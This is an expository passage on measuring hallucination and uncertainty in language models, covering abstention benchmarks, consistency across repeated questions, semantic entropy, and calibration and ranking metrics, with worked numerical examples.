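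- The answer is unknown, as with a scientific problem that nobody has solved.
- The question leaves out information that the answer depends on, as "Who won?" does.
- The question rests on a false premise, for example by asking when a country without a king crowned its present one.
- The answer is a matter of opinion.
- The answer has changed since the model's training data ended, so the model cannot know the current one.

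Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and found that larger ones were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Additional training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. The decline also occurred in mathematics and science, the subjects in which developers most often train models to reason. A carefully written instruction increased abstention but did not solve the problem.

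The incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe could explain this decline. Training for reasoning often uses problems with a single correct answer and rewards the model only for reaching it, so the model gets no reward for recognising that a problem lacks necessary information. However, AbstentionBench does not isolate this cause, and the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer reasoning models need to be tested separately.

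A model can do well on AbstentionBench and still have a high hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. It can learn to notice a missing detail or a false premise from the wording of a question, but nothing in the wording of an ordinary question about an obscure law shows that the model never learned the answer. An evaluator who expects users to ask both kinds of question should report abstention separately for each, along with the share of answerable questions the model declined.

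## Asking the same question several times

A single reply cannot show whether a model would give the same answer again. Suppose model A knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and repeats a learned error on the other 40, while model B has a 60% chance of being right each time it answers any question. Both should score about 60% if the evaluator asks each question once. If the evaluator asks each question twice, A gets the same 60 right both times, while B gets about 36 right both times, 48 right once, and 16 wrong both times.

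An evaluator can ask again in three ways:

- Repeating the question word for word changes only the random choices the model makes while picking words.
- Rewording the question, or shuffling its answer options, changes the prompt but not the right answer.
- Asking on another day allows for changes to the model, to any web pages it searches and sometimes to the right answer.

A model that always picks the first option in a list looks perfectly stable when the evaluator repeats the question, but very unstable when the evaluator shuffles the options. A consistency score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the evaluator varied.

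Repeating questions also reduces the number of different questions an evaluator can ask with a fixed number of replies. For a model with 60% accuracy, asking 1,000 questions once gives a margin of error of about 3 points either way. If the model is perfectly stable, asking 100 questions ten times each widens the margin to almost 10 points, because the repeated replies add no information about its accuracy. An evaluator can limit this loss of precision by asking every question once and repeating only a random sample of them.

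### Right or wrong, stable or unstable

| | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The user can ask again, or in other words, and still get the right answer. | The user was lucky. Someone else who asks may get a false answer. |
| Wrong | Every user gets the same false answer, and asking again seems to confirm it. | The user has a false answer, but asking again may expose the problem. |

Detecting an error that a model repeats every time requires an outside source. Lucky answers are also hard to spot, because accuracy gives them the same full credit as correct answers the model gives consistently.

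In *Rethinking Hallucinations* (EACL 2026), Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi put both unstable cells into one category, "randomness". They argue that an answer that depends on the wording may be false for the next user, even if it was right in the benchmark. One of their examples is a question about treating a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease, on which Llama3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct made the same error. When the researchers shuffled the options, Llama3-8B switched between answers, but Llama3-8B-Instruct kept choosing tetracycline, an antibiotic with known risks in pregnancy, so a doctor who asked it again would have been wrongly reassured.

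### Changing the prompt

Ganesh and colleagues tested 16 openly available models, with up to 30 billion parameters, on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They counted the option with the highest probability, adjusted for length, as the model's answer. This method uses no random sampling, so any change in the answer came from the prompt. They shuffled the answer options in Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, and the example questions that came before the real one in TruthfulQA.

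They measured consistency in two ways. The first, which they call ambiguity, is the share of questions on which at least two versions of the prompt led to different answers. The second is the chance, for a single question, that two randomly chosen versions lead to the same answer. They counted a question as stable if this chance was at least 0.8. If a model's answers to a question are split between two options, one option must appear under at least about 89% of the versions for the question to count as stable.

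The table gives percentages for the largest model tested in each of six families.

| Model | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ambiguity | Med-HALT accuracy | Med-HALT ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20.1 | 22.9 | 29.0 | 52.3 |
| Pythia-12B | 20.3 | 19.6 | 28.2 | 50.1 |
| Bloom-7.1B | 23.2 | 18.4 | 28.5 | 56.4 |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 33.0 | 21.8 | 34.8 | 60.5 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 39.3 | 17.1 | 34.6 | 31.0 |
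| OPT-30B | 22.6 | 23.4 | 28.3 | 50.0 |

The two Llama models have almost the same accuracy on Med-HALT, but Llama2 changed its answer on about twice as many questions as the other model. Accuracy varied little between versions of the prompt, with a standard deviation of at most 0.62 points on Med-HALT, because wrong answers became right about as often as right answers became wrong. Ganesh and colleagues put typical accuracy on the two benchmarks at 25% to 30%, but the models were consistently right on only 15% to 20% of the questions.

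Ambiguity overstates how often a model is guessing, because one unusual answer is enough for a question to count. If a model departs from its usual answer on 5% of prompt versions, an evaluator will see a change on about 23% of questions when trying five versions and about 64% when trying twenty. Ambiguity scores are therefore not comparable between studies that used different numbers of versions.

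On TruthfulQA, most errors were stable, which Ganesh and colleagues attribute to its focus on common misconceptions. They suggest that the models were effectively guessing on Med-HALT. That is plausible, but they shuffled the options only for Med-HALT. Many models favour an option because of its position, so the shuffling may explain some of the difference between the benchmarks. The models tested are old and small by 2026 standards, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones.

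The study also compared the average scores that four detectors gave to different kinds of answer. Stable and unstable answers had significantly different averages in 11 of the 12 combinations of detector and benchmark. Right and wrong answers differed significantly in 6 of the 12, and in none of the four on TruthfulQA. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that detectors detect "consistency, not correctness". "Not correctness" is too strong, since half of the comparisons found a difference between right and wrong answers, but the results fit the idea that these detectors mainly respond to uncertainty.

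Adding a search step made more answers consistently right on the two benchmarks where the researchers tried it. It also made some consistent errors inconsistent, because different wordings of a question retrieved different documents.

### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark that combines repetition with rewording. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 easy prompts in 136 families of four. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that the other prompts in a family change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. A model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on each of four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total. Google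 DeepMind drew six answers to each prompt, presumably to average over different sets of four.

Many benchmarks that allow several attempts give credit if any one of them succeeds. A model with a 90% chance of success on each attempt has a 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts, but only a 66% chance of succeeding all four times.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt, and they solved every family when one success in four attempts was enough. Under the strict rule, they passed 85.8% of the families on average. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%, and the weakest model passed 18.6%.

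Astra's errors were concentrated in a few families. Its single-attempt accuracy was 97.8%, so if its errors had been spread at random, it would have passed about 70% of the families (0.978 to the power of 16 is about 0.70). It passed 92.4%. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, most often by misjudging a position, direction or path or by miscounting objects. A user who works only with text may therefore see fewer failures than the overall score suggests.

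Clustering of errors also affects how well the scores predict performance on longer tasks. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most tasks that have many steps. If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy per step would be more likely to fail than succeed once a task reached 23 steps. If errors cluster by type and each task consists of similar steps, the model will nearly always complete some tasks and nearly always fail others.

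Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Because this rule selected questions on which models had been unreliable, the 85.8% does not estimate reliability on easy questions in general. Faisal reports that people also made mistakes, with human raters averaging 90.8% on a single attempt, even though at least three of the four raters had answered each original prompt correctly. The closest comparison for that score is Astra's 97.8%, which also comes from single attempts.

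### Asking again on another day

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The project's first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter identification and asylum support. Staff marked the replies by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on questions important to democracy. A chatbot counts as consistent if it gives "materially the same answer" over time and when asked in different ways, even if the wording of the answer changes.

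Many of the answers were accurate and reliable. Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in "a handful of cases", including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. Outdated information was a more general weakness, as some chatbots' answers did not reflect changes to a policy or figure. Full Fact chose questions of public interest, so the results do not show how often answers change on other subjects.

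Consistency and timeliness can conflict. If the government raises a benefit on Monday, a chatbot that gives the same figure on Sunday and Monday is consistent but wrong on Monday. The evaluator has to update the reference answer and check whether the chatbot's reply changed too. Corrections do not always change a chatbot's answers. In an earlier trial, Full Fact (2026) asked about false claims and fake content circulating online, and several models gave misinformation both before and after the charity had written about those claims and content.

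A chatbot's answer may also change overnight by chance. If a chatbot gives a false answer at random 30% of the time and a true one otherwise, its answers on two days will disagree 42% of the time, even if its developer changed nothing. An evaluator can check for this by asking the question several times each day. If the answers vary as much within a day as between days, randomness in the model's output is enough to explain the change.

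### Computing semantic entropy

The studies above count how often answers agree or stay correct. Farquhar and colleagues instead calculate one number from the spread of meanings among repeated answers, in four steps:

1. Sample ten answers with the same prompt, changing only the random seed. The sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words, is 1. A separate answer, sampled at a temperature of 0.1, serves as the model's best answer, and the grader marks only that one.
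2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, which means that if either is true, the other must be too. GPT-3.5 judges this with the question in view, so "Portugal" and "Fado is the national music of Portugal" can match. Each new answer is compared with the first answer in each existing group, and starts a new group if it matches none.
3. Estimate the probability of each group. Add up the probabilities that the model assigned to the answers in the group, then divide by the total for all the groups so that the results sum to 1.
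4. Compute the entropy of the group probabilities, *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on:

*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …)

Some companies do not reveal the probabilities their models assign to words. For these models, Farquhar and colleagues use a discrete version of their method that only counts answers. If *n* of *M* answers fall into a group, the group's probability is *n*/*M*. They found that this version detected wrong answers about as well as the full version.

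Suppose an evaluator asks for the year of an event and gets ten answers, of which six give 1998, three give 1999 and one gives 1996. The discrete version works like this:

| Answer | Count | *p* | −*p* ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.306 |
| 1999 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| 1996 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.898 |

The semantic entropy is about 0.90 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning, and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten had different meanings.

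### Where semantic entropy fails

The calculation does not use the reference answer, so the entropy in the example would still be 0.90 if the true year were 1999 instead of 1998. A model that incorrectly answers "Spain" to the fado question ten times has an entropy of zero, because its answers form a single group with a probability of 1, and ln 1 is 0.

Entropy can also be high when every answer is correct. LLaMA 2 answered the question about BSkyB's digital service sometimes with "1998" and sometimes with "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put them in separate groups. With five answers of each kind, the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69, although all ten are correct. A model that gives the right year eight times and one particular wrong year twice has an entropy of 0.50, so a detector would treat it as more certain than the model that is always right.

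Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the day and the year probably didn't matter here. But it would matter if the user had asked for an exact date, so no single rule for grouping answers suits every question.

### What else changes the value

Lowering the temperature makes likely answers more likely and reduces the entropy. Suppose the true probabilities of the three years at a temperature of 1 are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that the model chooses the year in a single step. The entropy at other temperatures would be:

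| Temperature | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.999, 0.001, almost 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.47, 0.33, 0.19 | 1.04 |

At a temperature of 0.1, an uncertain model looks almost perfectly stable. Rules that exclude unlikely words have a similar effect. Farquhar and colleagues sampled only from the most likely words that together made up 90% of the probability. In this example, that rule would remove 1996 and lower the entropy from 0.90 to 0.64. They still found that their method was not particularly sensitive to such details. Both can be true because a detector can still rank questions correctly if a lower temperature reduces the entropy of all of them.

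With few samples, the discrete version tends to underestimate the entropy because it misses rare answers. An answer with a 10% probability is absent from ten samples about 35% of the time, and from three samples about 73% of the time. For the three years in the example, the estimate would average 0.53 with three samples, 0.78 with ten and 0.89 with a hundred, compared with a true value of 0.90. The highest possible value also depends on the number of samples. It is 2.30 for ten answers and 1.39 for the four that Farquhar and colleagues compared for each question about a biography. A cut-off chosen for one test therefore cannot simply be reused for the other.

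Longer answers contain more details that can differ between replies. If a model always names Portugal but adds a different city each time, its replies may fall into separate groups even though the main answer never changes. This may be partly why semantic entropy rose with reply length in *The Illusion of Progress*.

Length also affects the version that uses probabilities, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a two-token answer has a probability of 0.25 and a six-token answer about 0.016. If these were the only two answers and each formed its own group, the short one would get most of the weight and the entropy would be 0.22. Farquhar and colleagues therefore average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them. Both answers then count equally, and the entropy is 0.69. They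 report that this adjustment has worked in practice but has little theoretical justification.

The grouping method can matter as much as the samples. Farquhar and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with DeBERTa, a much smaller model trained to judge entailment, and chose GPT-3.5 because its judgements agreed well with people's. Tong and colleagues found that better grouping made semantic entropy a better detector on SQuAD with passages.

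Requiring entailment in only one direction would put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in the same group and reduce the entropy in the BSkyB example to zero. But if the first answer were "1998", the same rule would also add "2 October 1998" to the group, hiding the contradiction between the two exact dates.

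## Scoring a model's confidence

Computing semantic entropy requires generating ten extra answers to every question and grouping them by meaning. Evaluators can get a confidence score with less computation, for instance by reading the probabilities of the words in a single answer or by asking the model how sure it is. The standard for a good score depends on how it will be used. If a tool sends doubtful answers to a person for checking, wrong answers should rank below right ones. If a doctor reads "90% sure", about nine in ten such answers should be right. A score can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other, and the questions in the benchmark affect both results.

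### Where confidence scores come from

| Source | Access needed | Graded answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The probability of each token in the answer | None |
| P(True) | The probability of one token in a follow-up reply | None, or up to about 20 as examples |
| Stated confidence | The text of the reply | None |
| Classifier on activations | The values inside the network | Hundreds |
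| Semantic entropy | Repeated answers | None |

The simplest score is the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. This score favours short answers. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, describe two alternatives. Length-normalised probability is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which for *L* tokens is the *L*-th root of their product. Minimum token probability is the probability of the least likely token.

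Suppose a model is unsure which country fado comes from and gives "Portugal" a probability of 0.30. The table shows two ways of writing that answer and, for comparison, a longer answer to another question.

| Answer | Product | Length-normalised | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Portugal" alone, as one token | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| A sentence of seven tokens: "Portugal" at 0.30, the others at 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
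| Twenty tokens, each at 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Multiplying the token probabilities gives the confident twenty-token answer nearly the same score as the doubtful ones. Length normalisation corrects this, but it also obscures the model's uncertainty about the country by averaging it with six words that were easy to predict. The minimum token probability reveals that uncertainty, although in other answers the least likely token may just be an unusual choice of word. In Bouchard and Chauhan's tests with Gemini 1.0 Pro, the minimum gave a higher F1 than length normalisation on four question sets, including NQ-Open, and a lower F1 on two sets of mathematical problems.

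Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of P(True) in which they listed several sampled answers in the prompt, repeated the most probable one and asked the model whether it was "(a) True" or "(b) False". The score is the probability the model assigns to "a". They also put up to 20 examples with correct verdicts in the prompt, so this version needs some graded answers as well as the extra samples.

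A stated confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes when asked how sure it is. It is often the only confidence measure that is easy to get, because most companies with leading models do not reveal token probabilities (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, *Confidence Comes from Experience*, 2026). Stated confidence can change for reasons unrelated to the answer. In the conversations studied in *Not One Belief* (2026), most of the change in stated confidence came from one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and followed the number of turns rather than the evidence.

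The last source is a classifier, a small program trained on graded answers to predict errors from the model's activations, the values inside the network. Farquhar and colleagues trained theirs on the final activations for 400 questions from each set. Phillips and colleagues used 700 questions and read the activations just before the model wrote its first word, so a system could decline without generating an answer. Both methods require access to the model's internals, and a classifier trained on one kind of question may do worse on another.

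### Ranking and calibration on five answers

Suppose a model gives five answers with the confidences below. The last column is the rejection accuracy, which is the model's accuracy if it gives only the answers down to that row and withholds the rest.

| Confidence | Result | Accuracy down to this row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Right | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| 0.90 | Wrong | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| 0.80 | Right | 2/3 = 0.67 |
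| 0.60 | Right | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 0.40 | Wrong | 3/5 = 0.60 |

AUROC compares each right answer with each wrong one, which makes six pairs. The right answer at 0.95 ranks above both wrong ones, while the right answers at 0.80 and 0.60 each rank above only the wrong one at 0.40. Four of the six pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67.

The mean of the five rejection accuracies is 0.70. With many answers, these accuracies form a curve, and the area under it is called the area under the rejection accuracy curve (AURAC). Farquhar and colleagues introduced this measure to show how much accuracy users would gain if a system withheld its least confident answers.

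Neither AUROC nor AURAC uses the actual size of the confidences, only their order. The Brier score does use it. It counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and averages the squared differences between these values and the confidences:

(0.05² + 0.90² + 0.20² + 0.40² + 0.40²) / 5 = 0.23

A lower Brier score is better, and the wrong answer given with 0.90 confidence contributes more than two-thirds of the total. On average, a model gets its best Brier score by reporting its true chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, stating a confidence of 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 1 gives 0.30.

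Expected calibration error is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins of answers with similar confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. With ten equal-width bins, each closed at its upper end, each of the five answers falls into its own bin and the error is 0.39. With two bins divided at 0.5, the error is 0.13.

Now suppose the model halves every confidence:

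| Measure | Original | Halved |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Mean rejection accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Brier score | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Calibration error, ten bins | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Calibration error, two bins | 0.13 | 0.24 |

The order of the answers stays the same, so AUROC and rejection accuracy don't change. The Brier score gets worse because the model is right 60% of the time but its average confidence is now about 37%. The ten-bin calibration error improves because each bin contains only one or two answers and the gaps between confidence and accuracy mostly reflect chance, so the improvement is misleading.

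Calibration error is hard to estimate from small tests. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), GPT-6 Luna had a calibration error of 0.113 on 52 patient cases, and GPT-6 Sol had an error of 0.074. The researchers warn that these estimates, which use ten bins, depend on the choice of bins. A perfectly calibrated model whose confidences were spread evenly over ten bins would have an average error of about 0.14 on 52 cases by chance alone, so the difference between Luna and Sol is weak evidence that Sol is better calibrated. A third model, Microsoft-Decision-1, was clearly overconfident, with an error of 0.331, yet its AUROC was 0.811.

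Well-calibrated confidence scores can also be useless for finding errors. If the model's confidence in the example were 0.60 for all five answers, its calibration error would be zero, but its AUROC would be 0.5. Its Brier score would be 0.24, almost as good as the original 0.23.

GPT-4.1's results in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) show that calibration can improve a lot without better ranking. In a task with images, the model got 296 of 554 placements right (53%), while its token probabilities averaged 0.973. The researchers then recalculated the probabilities at a temperature of 16.5, which made them much more even. The calibration error fell from 0.442 to 0.157 and the Brier score from 0.439 to 0.271, but AUROC, which measures ranking, went from 0.644 to 0.623, a change small enough to be due to chance. The corrected Brier score was still worse than the 0.249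 the model would have got by stating 53% every time.

### How the number of wrong answers affects the scores

AURAC rises with the model's accuracy. If a detector ranks answers at random, withholding some of them does not change the expected accuracy, so its AURAC is about equal to the accuracy. A perfect detector keeps accuracy at 100% until only wrong answers are left to add. For a model with accuracy *a*, its AURAC is

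*a*(1 − ln *a*)

A perfect detector scores 0.85 on a model with 50% accuracy, which is lower than the 0.90 that a useless detector scores on a model with 90% accuracy. Phillips and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting how far a detector falls short of a perfect ranking of the same answers.

Precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, depends heavily on how often the models are wrong. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detectors on four small models, each answering 50 questions from each of three sets. The models got 2.5% wrong on ARC-Challenge, 74% on Natural Questions and 93% on TruthfulQA. The table applies an imaginary detector that flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones to 1,000 answers at each of these error rates.

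| Question set | Wrong | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 2.5% | 20 | 98 | 17% |
| Natural Questions | 74% | 592 | 26 | 96% |
| TruthfulQA | 93% | 744 | 7 | 99% |

On ARC-Challenge, five out of six warnings would be false alarms, although the detector separates right from wrong answers equally well in all three sets. Its 99% precision on TruthfulQA is only six percentage points higher than the 93% it would get by flagging every answer.

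A cut-off chosen on one benchmark can also be useless on another because the base rate differs. When Cherif chose cut-offs on TruthfulQA, the detectors' average F1 was 0.82 on Natural Questions and 0.06 on ARC-Challenge. Flagging every answer would have given F1 scores of 0.85 and 0.05, respectively.

AUROC avoids this dependence but is noisy when few answers are wrong. With 400 answers, an AUROC of 0.80 has a margin of error of roughly 0.1 if 20 are wrong and about 0.04 if 160 are. The highest AUROC for a whole question set in *HalluScan*, 0.932, comes from a detector that measures agreement between repeated answers on ARC-Challenge. Only five of the 200 answers were wrong, and Cherif urges caution about the result. If a sixth wrong answer had received more confidence than every right one, the AUROC would have been about 0.78.

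Cherif also reversed the scores of three detectors after finding that they tended to rate right answers as more suspicious than wrong ones. For one of them, semantic entropy, this raised the AUROC on ARC-Challenge from 0.30 to 0.70. Cherif suggests that small models repeat the same misconception when they are wrong and vary their phrasing when they are right. An evaluator needs graded answers to discover that a score should be reversed, so the reversed figures overstate how well these detectors would have worked on new questions. The reversal also made one detector, which searches for evidence, worse. Its AUROC over all 600 answers was 0.454 after the reversal, which means it was 0.546 before.

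When answers from question sets with different base rates are combined, a detector can also get a high overall AUROC by recognising difficult questions, even if it cannot tell which answers to them are wrong. The best detector in *HalluScan* had an AUROC of 0.688 over all 600 answers. A rule that ranked answers only by question set, trusting ARC-Challenge most and TruthfulQA least, would have scored 0.91.

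Calibration measures depend on difficulty too. Models taking Humanity's Last Exam must state a confidence with each answer, and the leaderboard reports a calibration error that gives extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, models had accuracies below 10% and calibration errors above 80 points when the test came out. In November 2026, the leading entry had 54.8% accuracy and an error of 39 points. Calibration error can fall because accuracy rises, even if models are no better at recognising their errors. For example, a model that always states 90% confidence has a calibration error of 85 points at 5% accuracy and 35 points at 55% accuracy. The second entry, with 46.5% accuracy and an error of 20 points, must have stated an average confidence of at most about 67%, so it was more cautious than the model in this example.

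Most questions entered the exam only if several leading models had failed them, which makes those models look overconfident. Even a well-calibrated model that always states 80% confidence would have a calibration error of 80 points on the questions it had missed if it gave the same answers again.

The Brier score, where lower is better, has a similar weakness. A model that knows nothing, guesses among four options and accurately states 25% confidence has an expected score of 0.1875. This is better than the 0.25 expected from a model that has narrowed each question down to two options and accurately states 50%. For this reason, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares Brier scores with the 0.1875 baseline. Five of the 15 models tested scored worse than this baseline. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, and Gemini had an accuracy of 82.7%.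 Gemini would have scored 0.143 if it had stated 82.7% for every answer, so its confidence did help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Semantic entropy and its competitors

Farquhar and colleagues compared semantic entropy with other confidence scores on five question sets, using six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Naive entropy in the table is the entropy of the length-normalised answer probabilities, calculated without grouping answers by meaning.

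| Confidence score | AUROC, average of 30 combinations |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | 0.691 |
| Classifier on activations | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy's average score stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across all the model families and sizes tested. P(True) seemed to improve in larger models, so the gap between the two methods may be smaller for current models.

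Unlike semantic entropy, the classifier can in principle detect errors that a model repeats every time. Farquhar and colleagues infer from the classifier's lower score that confabulations are a main category of error. This is reasonable for the models they tested, but the classifier was simple and may have done poorly for other reasons. The inference is also weaker for larger models, since Tan and colleagues found that a larger share of those models' errors was consistent.

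The best method can depend on how many answers a system withholds. On biographies written by GPT-4, semantic entropy had a higher AUROC and AURAC than P(True). The remaining claims were also more accurate with semantic entropy when the system rejected fewer than about 20% of them, but P(True) did slightly better when it rejected more.

### Deciding when to answer

A hospital might want a system that answers only when it can keep errors below 10%. Phillips and colleagues tested whether confidence scores can be used to meet such targets in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each question set, they used 150 graded questions to choose a confidence cut-off that kept the error rate at or below the target. They then applied the cut-off to 150 other questions and measured the gap between the actual error rate and the target, averaged over targets from 5% to 30%.

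| Questions | Confidence score | AUROC | Gap from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Length-normalised token probability | 0.646 | 0.189 |
| TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | 0.826 | 0.084 |
| TriviaQA | Classifier on activations | 0.801 | 0.061 |
| TriviaQA | Semantic entropy and classifier | 0.839 | 0.053 |
| BioASQ | Length-normalised token probability | 0.662 | 0.278 |
| BioASQ | Semantic entropy | 0.760 | 0.109 |
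| BioASQ | Classifier on activations | 0.721 | 0.215 |
| BioASQ | Semantic entropy and classifier | 0.744 | 0.156 |

These are averages over the four models, and the rows for the combined score are calculated from the results that Phillips and colleagues give for each model. Semantic entropy had the highest AUROC of any single score on both sets, but it missed the targets by 8 to 11 percentage points.

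Many answers, including some wrong ones, had a semantic entropy of almost exactly zero. No cut-off can separate answers with the same score. Suppose 60 of 100 answers have zero entropy and 9 of those 60 are wrong. The strictest cut-off that still accepts any answers leaves an error rate of 15%, so the system can reach a 5% target only by declining every question. The classifier gave these answers different scores, which is why Phillips and colleagues combined it with semantic entropy.

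The researchers conclude that entropy alone is not enough to decide safely when to answer, and the gaps support this for small models. Their remedy, adding the classifier, had mixed results. It helped on TriviaQA, where it reduced Gemma's gap from 0.215 to 0.057. On BioASQ, it lowered AUROC for three of the four models and widened the average gap, mostly because Qwen's grew from 0.197 to 0.389. The gaps are also rough. If a system answers 75 of the 150 test questions, a 5% target allows only three errors, and one more or fewer changes the error rate by over a point. When a system declined every question, the researchers counted the model's full error rate as the gap, even though such a system gives no false answers.

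A higher AUROC did not guarantee a smaller gap from the targets. On TriviaQA, length-normalised probability had an AUROC of 0.783 for Ministral 8B and missed the targets by 3.1 points, while semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.884 for Llama 3.2 3B and missed them by 4.1 points. An evaluator who plans to set an error limit should therefore test the cut-off itself on new questions.

### When the model reasons first

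Asking a model to reason step by step usually makes it more accurate, but it can also make the remaining errors harder to detect. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested this on multiple-choice questions, using the token probabilities of the options as the confidence score.

| Model and questions | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, step by step | AUROC, direct | AUROC, step by step |
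|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Challenge | 90.5% | 97.7% | 0.860 | 0.774 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 80.8% | 91.6% | 0.800 | 0.761 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, ARC-Challenge | 67.4% | 87.9% | 0.782 | 0.702 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, MMLU | 54.6% | 77.4% | 0.718 | 0.642 |

After reasoning, the models gave high probabilities to wrong answers almost as often as to right ones. Part of the drop in AUROC may come from a change in the errors, because reasoning probably corrects the mistakes that were easiest to detect. Llama's errors on ARC-Challenge fell from about 111 to 27, so its AUROC after reasoning is less certain. A user would still be better off with reasoning, because even without a detector, the share of wrong answers would fall from 9.5% to 2.3%.

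Cheng and colleagues then tried eight detectors on open-ended questions and summaries. AUROC fell in 440 of 768 comparisons (57%). The choice of grader seems to matter, since for seven of the detectors AUROC fell in 66% of comparisons graded by text matching and 53% of those graded by meaning. Text matching tends to reject long replies, and reasoning makes replies longer, so some of the measured drop may come from the grader. The multiple-choice results are better evidence because the model picks from fixed options.

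Step-by-step reasoning did the most harm to detectors that ask a model to judge its own answer, according to Cheng and colleagues. In one example, a model named the wrong film as Walter Matthau's first. When it reasoned step by step, it added that its answer came from reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia, and its stated confidence rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Repeated sampling still gave some sign of the error, because the correct film, *The Kentuckian*, appeared in 3 of 15 answers. The study tested only models with openly available weights, so its results may not apply to the larger commercial models that now reason by default.

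### Stated confidence in current models

*EarthRecord* (November 2026) is a benchmark of 226 questions about landscape changes recorded by satellites. A model can compute some of the answers from recorded measurements, while others require a map. Each model gives a confidence between 0 and 1, and the table shows its average confidence as a percentage beside its accuracy.

| Model | AUROC | Computed: stated | Computed: right | Map: stated | Map: right |
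|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.84 | 71% | 95.9% | 62% | 77.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.79 | 71% | 94.2% | 63% | 78.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.78 | 88% | 94.9% | 82% | 87.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.76 | 88% | 93.9% | 77% | 80.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.70 | 62% | 85.0% | 45% | 60.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.67 | 78% | 79.2% | 55% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.67 | 94% | 91.8% | 91% | 66.1% |

Earlier studies often found models overconfident, but most of these models were underconfident. Claude Sonnet 5.5's confidence was 16 to 25 points below its accuracy, yet it had the best AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right from wrong answers. GPT-6 Luna's average confidence was within 4 points of its accuracy on both kinds of question, but it was among the worst at separating right from wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash's confidence was nearly the same on both kinds, although its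 accuracy was 26 points lower on the map questions.

Models that state the same confidence can differ in accuracy. On a chart-reading quiz in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6 Sol got 97.1% right and Gemini 84.3%. These accuracies are approximate because the quiz had only 34 underlying questions, each in three variants.

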